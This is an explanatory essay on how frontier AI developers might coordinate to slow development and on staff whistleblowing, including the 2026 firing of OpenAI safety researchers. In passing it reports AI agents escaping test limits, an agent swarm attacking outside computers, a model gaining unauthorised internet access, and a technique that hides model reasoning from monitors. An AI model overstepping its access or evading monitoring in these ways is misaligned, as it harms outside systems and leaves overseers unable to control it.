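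Fines and legal liability reduce what a developer gains by racing while its rivals hold back. Askell and colleagues think such outside pressures are the most likely reason drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. Industry schemes can help too, but they seem to need someone who can punish members. American nuclear operators inspect each other through an industry institute that has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator. Askell and colleagues note that this scheme has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent, possibly because the regulator can impose penalties.

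Fast detection of cheating also makes racing alone less attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and compares it with the expected value of cheating first. Suppose winning the race is worth 2, losing is worth nothing and a race carries a 20% risk of disaster. If a state can build a big lead before anyone notices, it has a 90% chance of winning, and cheating has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If the rival notices at once, the chance of winning is close to 50% and the expected value falls to about 0.8, which is less than the value of keeping the agreement.

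Developers deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish a broken promise next time. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a one-time interaction. They add that cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may break an agreement without meaning to, and that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has.

### Sharing discoveries with a laggard

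A leader could pay a laggard not to race, but the laggard may fear that the leader will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to compete. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a different bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one risky kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. These discoveries keep the laggard strong enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The pact can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

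The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully and inspects them to check that they are not diverting material to weapons.

When the rewards for being first are high, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a laggard far behind has no credible threat, while one just behind could use the leader's discoveries to overtake it. That is a problem for American developers, which Amodei estimates are rarely more than a few months apart. A leader could still share safety methods, which help a rival catch up less than training methods do, but this may not be enough to persuade the rival to give anything up.

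### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have made several promises that depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Askell and colleagues quote, promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards protect the world less once a similar system is available without them. But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful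 rival with a comparable system. If every careful developer had such a clause, one careless company could lead them all to lower their standards.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would catch up or take the lead.

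In the assurance game, it is sensible for Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause, because a company that stops while its rivals race gets a payoff of 0. But dropping the pledge also removed a reason for rivals to believe that Anthropic would hold back. A pledge to pause is also most useful when the race is close and a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and the new policy lets Anthropic continue under those conditions.

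In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) treats this as a serious offer from a market leader, but notes that no developer paused after tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, called the June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. A conditional offer is easy to make, so it is weak evidence of a company's intentions until the company helps build the checks that would show whether the condition has been met.

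Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei has not explained how the company would find this out.

### The attempts of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for a pause. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines,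 wrote that the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge matters in an assurance game, where a developer that wants to hold back must also believe that others want to.

The first pauses came after AI agents escaped their limits during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Neither company stopped all development.

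On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

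1. Each developer admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all supported Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

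Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips to most developers, did not support one either. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed his opposition among the main obstacles, along with the profit motive and competition at home and abroad.

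The payoffs may explain part of this split. If everyone slows down, the leading company keeps its position, while a trailing company may give up its chance to catch up. Suppose the trailing company values mutual restraint at 2.5 instead of 4, and still values racing alone at 3. It is then in a prisoner's dilemma even though the leader is in an assurance game, so no promise from the leader can persuade it to hold back. A chip supplier has even less to gain from restraint, since it sells more when all its customers race.

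Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei favours would protect large companies from newcomers, which could not afford to comply. This self-interest is real, and it is a reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the limits and to apply expensive duties only to the most capable models. It does not prove that a slowdown would be bad for everyone else.

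### What had followed by December

Later in September, after an internal model gained unauthorised access to the internet, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its "most capable models", as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said that the pause had come at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

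On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is a set of voluntary safety commitments, so Meta and Nvidia could accept it without supporting a slowdown. The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). None of the commitments CNA lists limits how fast a company may develop its models.

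In late November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits to the capability of their models, and not cross them until researchers had reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman endorsed the idea. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

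On 30 November, Anthropic unilaterally delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for a law that would slow every frontier developer, but he still rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

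The six-week delay was small but not trivial. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, which works out to growth of about 27% in six weeks. Anthropic probably lost less progress than that, because smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

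Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The rise is therefore poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, or of how much a developer risks with investors by holding back alone.

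The overall pace had not obviously slowed. A few weeks before the November essay, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Sharing information and the limits of competition law

Developers can already exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but sharing it doesn't commit them to hold back.

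An agreement to pause is legally much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of an agreement between competitors under the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, whatever justification the companies offer. This usually includes agreements to limit output, and Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as one.

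He examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause, other developers would pause work on similar models, and all would resume once the danger was under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low, because there is no agreement.
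- If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, the risk is high.

To make a pause credible, companies would have to notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who broke the deal, and a prosecutor could use all of this as evidence of an agreement. Safety may not be a defence, because the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competition on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state prosecutors who can ignore federal promises of leniency.

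Companies have asked for clearer rules. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are lawful. Felstead supports new guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, although the commission's chairman has already expressed suspicion of such requests. A law requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would be a cleaner solution, because developers would not be conspiring by obeying it.

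It would also address the problem of trust more directly. A legal penalty applies even to companies that never wanted to agree, and it makes racing while others hold back less attractive. Askell and colleagues call this low advantage, and as the table above shows, it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese developers. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which limits how long American companies could hold back alone without losing that lead. His September essay proposes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

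In September 2026 the White House announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. It could stop either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country builds. It might still help the two countries reach an agreement. If one government takes the small risk of reporting an embarrassing incident and the other does the same, each gains some evidence of how the other behaves. But either can also conceal its worst incidents, and the other may never find out.

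The New Indian Express criticises Amodei for asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead through controls on chip exports. It argues that in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. That claim is too strong, because the model's measure of the gap between rivals includes computing power, so chip controls could also affect a laggard's chances of winning. But chip controls don't give China a reason to trust an American promise. Officials who say that whoever wins in AI wins everything also make an agreement harder to reach, because they make the prize seem larger.

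### Which promises outsiders can check

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It did not cover underground tests, which were not detectable that way. Later treaties limited missiles that satellites could count. AI developers have mostly proposed limits on things that are harder to observe. For example, a data centre training a new model can look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

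| Promise | What a checker would need | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | The public release date | The developer uses the model internally in the meantime |
| Delay pretraining by six weeks | The original schedule and the training computers' records | Smaller-scale research continues |
| Wait 14 days before using a model for capability research | Logs of the model's use | The developer labels capability research as safety work |
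| Do not cross a common perplexity limit | Access to the model and a secret test text | Later training adds abilities that the measure misses |
| Report flaws and incidents | Knowledge of what the sender had found | Silence looks the same as having nothing to report |

Pachocki's limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely pieces of text to come next. An evaluator could measure this without trusting the developer's results. But a model can learn to use tools or work for longer without becoming much better at predicting text, so a perplexity limit would need to be combined with tests of what the model can do.

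Anthropic's delay is harder to check. Tech Trenches notes that no outsider saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic's share prospectus mentions a delay, which is some evidence because a false statement there could bring legal penalties. An embedded evaluator with access to the schedule and computer records could provide better evidence. The 14-day rule would require more judgement, since the same experiment may improve both a model's safety and its abilities.

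An international halt would also require governments to find and monitor the relevant computers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should build the ability to stop dangerous AI development before deciding whether to use it. They list about 400 research questions, including which computers governments would need to monitor after a halt and how to detect violations on computers they already know about. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, but a government that wanted only a modest limit on the pace of development would face many of the same questions.

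## What staff can say inside and outside the company

Employees can often see whether a company is keeping its promises long before an outside checker could. They know whether a paused training run has restarted, and whether a team has relabelled capability research as safety work. Outsiders benefit from this knowledge only if an employee passes it on, and an employee who does so can miss a promotion or lose their job.

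An employee with a concern usually raises it first with a manager. If the manager does nothing, the employee can take it to the safety team, an internal hotline or a board committee, and after that to someone outside the company.

### How a concern travels inside the company

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that New York Times reporters saw the messages. The employees also said that OpenAI added no safeguards after their warning, but their word is the only evidence for this. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI takes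 such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

The two employees were probably asking for something useful. In October, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). However, OpenAI ran this test itself, and its engineers already knew what the attack looked like.

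Managers also have a reason to discount warnings in general. Suppose one warning in twenty is about a problem that would have led to a serious accident. A manager who delays a release for every warning will seem wrong nineteen times out of twenty, and each delay costs money.

A safety team has no product to ship, but it still depends on executives for its resources and may have no power to stop a release. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's computing power, but when Leike resigned in May 2024, he said the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI closed the team the same week, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

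The safety team may also lack the information it needs, because companies compartmentalise their secrets so that employees can see only the projects they work on. OpenAI's staff have asked for tighter controls. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* recounts that, before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, some warned managers and the board that people with access to the source code could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI says it now keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. This makes theft harder but leaves fewer people able to notice a dangerous change. An engineer outside the compartment may see a strange result and be unable to look for its cause.

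Restricting information to small groups also weakens hotlines. If only four people knew about a failed test, the company can narrow the source of an anonymous report to those four. A hotline lets staff bypass their manager, but it helps little if the reports go to the executives who set the deadline. In 2024 the Office of Senator Schatz published a letter asking OpenAI to describe its reporting channels and who receives the reports. Earlier that year, an investigation had cleared OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to rejoin the board. According to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer, employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

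The board should be able to consider a concern without the pressure of deadlines. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety practice across the company, according to the Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

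Raising concerns with the board can still be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo warning that foreign spies could steal the company's models and methods, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the personnel department gave him an official warning for this, and the company later questioned him about the team's loyalty. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises his account, which is one side of a dispute. OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear at the time what they had leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

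Fear of seeming disloyal is hard to measure, but dissent can be very visible. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that he return and the board resign, so colleagues could easily work out who had not signed. Four safety-minded employees, including Leike and Aschenbrenner, appear not to have signed, and all four had left or lost their jobs by the following May. They had various reasons for leaving, so their departures do not show that anyone punished them for refusing to sign.

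Frontier developers pay staff partly in shares that vest (become the employee's own) over several years, which adds to the pressure to stay silent. An employee with $2 million in vested shares would lose $20,000 on them if a public warning reduced the company's value by 1%, but being fired would also forfeit any unvested shares, which could be worth another $2 million. For most employees, the threat of dismissal is a much stronger reason for silence than any effect on the share price.

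### Why companies want confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. The most valuable information is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. Spies may want much more than weights. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Court filings also accuse him of using an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, according to UA.News. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

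Trade secrets can be hard to separate from safety information. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", but he also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A leak intended to warn the public of a danger could start such a race, because every rival would also learn that the technique works.

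Confidentiality also helps people to be frank. An engineer is more likely to write "this test failed and I don't know why" if it won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But staff also need to be able to criticise a plan without fearing for their jobs, and confidentiality doesn't protect them from their own employer.

These arguments justify keeping model designs secret more than they justify hiding safety failures. Anthropic has tried to draw a line between the two. In October 2026 it told staff that they should share information with METR, an outside evaluator, except for certain categories such as model architectures. A clear rule means employees don't have to guess what they can share, but it helps less when the design itself is the danger, as some researchers believed it was with Astra.

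### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. Companies often offer extra money in return for silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and said he had given up his shares so that he could criticise the company. He estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

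Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should not have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and carried his signature. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Even if OpenAI never used the clause, fear of losing their shares may have led people to sign and stay silent, and there is no way to count any warnings they withheld.

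In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces the text. The signatories asked developers of advanced AI to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no threats to vested pay because of such criticism
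- an anonymous way for current and former staff to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* fairly criticised the signatories for giving few details of the dangers they had seen. But the signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, which would also explain the missing details.

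The fourth principle would be the biggest concession for a company, because it would let employees publish its secrets if they decided that internal channels had failed. OpenAI clearly moved towards the first principle when it dropped its exit terms. By 2026 its employees could also criticise it in public while still working there. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. thezvi quotes both posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

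### Publishing the rules and the results

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Of the seven developers compared in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 AI Safety Index, it was the only one that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, began a campaign that summer to persuade the others to do the same. The campaign also asks companies to publish outcomes.

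A published reporting policy lets employees compare employers and check who will read their reports. It also gives lawyers and journalists a standard to hold the company to. To judge whether the reporting channel works, outsiders would also need to know how many reports the company received, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later. If a company receives only a few reports a year, publishing these figures might identify someone, so the company could show the details to an independent evaluator and publish a summary.

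### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and another safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. The dispute grew out of their work on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems check the intermediate steps that many current models write before answering for signs of bad intentions. Korbak and Balesni had co-led a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models this way. A model that does more of its reasoning internally may be stronger, but less of its reasoning can be monitored.

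The fullest account of the events is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, proposed that companies agree not to make their models' reasoning more opaque. Balesni wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

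Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help with the logs, and Korbak says the two communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

After The Information published its story about Astra, OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

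OpenAI first said, without naming them, that the employees it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. On 8 October the former employees published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They said they had acted in good faith and within the norms of the time, and that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open dialogue between its researchers and outside safety organisations. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with such organisations.

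OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that the Financial Express published in full. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also told NPR, the American public radio network, that all three had violated policies more than once, according to NPR's report, carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

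| Point in dispute | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing secrets | All three mishandled sensitive information | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company | OpenAI has not identified the information or published evidence that it left the company |
| Signal | The company had not approved the app, but its use was not the only reason | Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders cited disappearing messages; Korbak calls them basic security practice | Both sides accept that researchers used Signal; what the vanished messages contained is not public |
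| An executive's mailbox | The access itself was not a problem | Wang says OpenAI gave her repeated access as the reason; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | OpenAI has not explained what else she did wrong |
| Motive | The company does not fire people for raising concerns | They believe that OpenAI fired them for their safety work | Their earlier disagreements with the company are known, but no published document shows why it fired them |

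Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that talking to METR was his job. All three researchers deny being the source for The Information's story, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of that leak.

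The two sides agree on what OpenAI should do next. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" supported the three recommendations, and the company publicly repeated much of this. However, thezvi points out that OpenAI would probably have said so even if it didn't mean it, because no developer would announce that it opposes open dialogue. Clear rules for contact with outsiders would be better evidence of sincerity, since employees could rely on them in a later dispute.

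Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have found real violations, but only because it was already suspicious of employees who spoke often with outside safety groups. One test would be how the company treats people who break the same rules but have never criticised it. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes a less political explanation from Balesni, who said that part of him wishes it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

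OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing its evidence, and the evidence may contain secrets. But even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know which rule a colleague broke may avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His report is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, although current employees who felt this way would have good reason not to say so publicly.

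The dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which commits it to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) uses the case to argue that self-policing companies share only what they want. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Their argument about incentives holds even if OpenAI's account is right, because under a voluntary system the company alone decides what evidence outsiders see.

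On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information, and requested answers by 13 November. Constantin adds that, according to the lawmakers, OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack in its reply to an earlier letter.

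No lawsuit or ruling over the dismissals had become public by early December. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attacks. He blamed a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested this claim, and a ruling on the attacks might not establish why OpenAI fired the researchers.

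One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, has not come true so far. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Inc. Russia (2026) notes that OpenAI can still withhold some material for security or intellectual property reasons. The evaluators will also depend on employees to tell them where to look, and Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell them what is going on.

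### Resignation as a signal

Employees who can't change a decision can resign and explain why. Two resignations drew wide attention in 2026. One was by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left in September, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested.

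David Robinson left OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In a resignation essay quoted by thezvi, he argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also argued that nobody yet knows how to make more capable models behave safely when people are not watching, and that solving this problem requires new science.

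The two warnings are different kinds of evidence. Coxon reported what researchers believe about the future. Their beliefs matter because they understand the technology better than most people, but they can't observe the probability of extinction and may be wrong about it. Robinson described how OpenAI works, which he saw for himself and others can check. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI and so has a reason to defend it, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". His agreement is stronger support than agreement from the company's critics.

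A resignation is more credible than a critical post because the employee loses something by leaving, and loses more if they give up shares. But people also leave for better jobs or after quarrels, and a public warning can bring them attention. Outsiders should give more weight to a resignation when the person worked directly on the problem, describes specific practices and gave up a lot to leave.

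An employee's departure may harm the company's safety work more than it harms the employee. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a declining organisation, exit (leaving) and voice (complaining from inside). He pointed out that the people who care most about quality may leave first, and that the organisation then loses the voice most likely to improve it. OpenAI's history is consistent with this. By May 2024 only three of the ten research and technical contributors to the Superalignment team's December 2023 announcement still worked at OpenAI, according to Transformer's count.

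The fewer critics a team has, the more protection it loses when one leaves. Suppose each critic independently has a 30% chance of spotting and challenging a particular unsafe decision. If a team with five critics loses one, the chance that at least one critic challenges the decision falls from about 83% to 76%. If a team with two critics loses one, the chance falls from 51% to 30%.

Each new resignation may tell the public less than the one before, unless the person leaving reveals something new. Robinson called his own announcement "something of a cliché". When many critics have already left, one who still has access to unreleased models and to decision-makers may do more good by staying. This argument fails if managers ignore every objection, because the critic's presence then changes nothing and may make the company look more careful than it is. The argument is also weaker for someone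 who knows about a specific danger that managers refuse to fix. That person may need to go to a regulator, whether or not they resign.

Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Robinson said that today's systems were far more capable and dangerous than those of six months earlier. A researcher who left before then can explain how the company makes decisions, but knows little about its newest models.

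### Whether staff pressure has changed company decisions

The clearest case of staff power over an AI developer is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, when nearly all the staff opposed the board and won within days. It showed that a developer can't easily function without its employees. But the staff were defending their chief executive, and it would be much harder to unite 95% of them behind a safety demand that delayed products and reduced the value of their shares.

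OpenAI's decision to back down on exit agreements in 2024 is better evidence that staff can influence safety, because it made it easier for staff to give warnings later. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the agreement gave reporters a strong example, and the company changed its terms within days of the publicity. The effect of his refusal cannot be separated from the effect of the press coverage.

In 2025 some former employees also joined independent experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes. The attorneys general later let OpenAI restructure but obtained 20 concessions, including the requirement that directors put the mission first in safety decisions. They might have demanded concessions even without the request.

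Wang and other employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and by mid-September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported a slower pace. Shortly before their statements, Coxon resigned and the Hugging Face attack was disclosed. Amodei cited the attack as one of his reasons. The employees had given executives a proposal they could adopt when circumstances changed, but the letter was probably not enough on its own to persuade them.

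OpenAI employees had warned about the company's security since before late 2022, and in August 2026, after the attack, a senior executive moved a quarter of the engineers in his division to security work, according to one source cited by UA.News. The company had made other improvements, but it does not say which came from staff warnings.

The known cases may make private warnings look less effective than they are. When a manager listens and fixes a problem, journalists usually have nothing to report, while an ignored warning becomes news if an accident follows. Figures on the outcomes of internal reports would help correct this bias.

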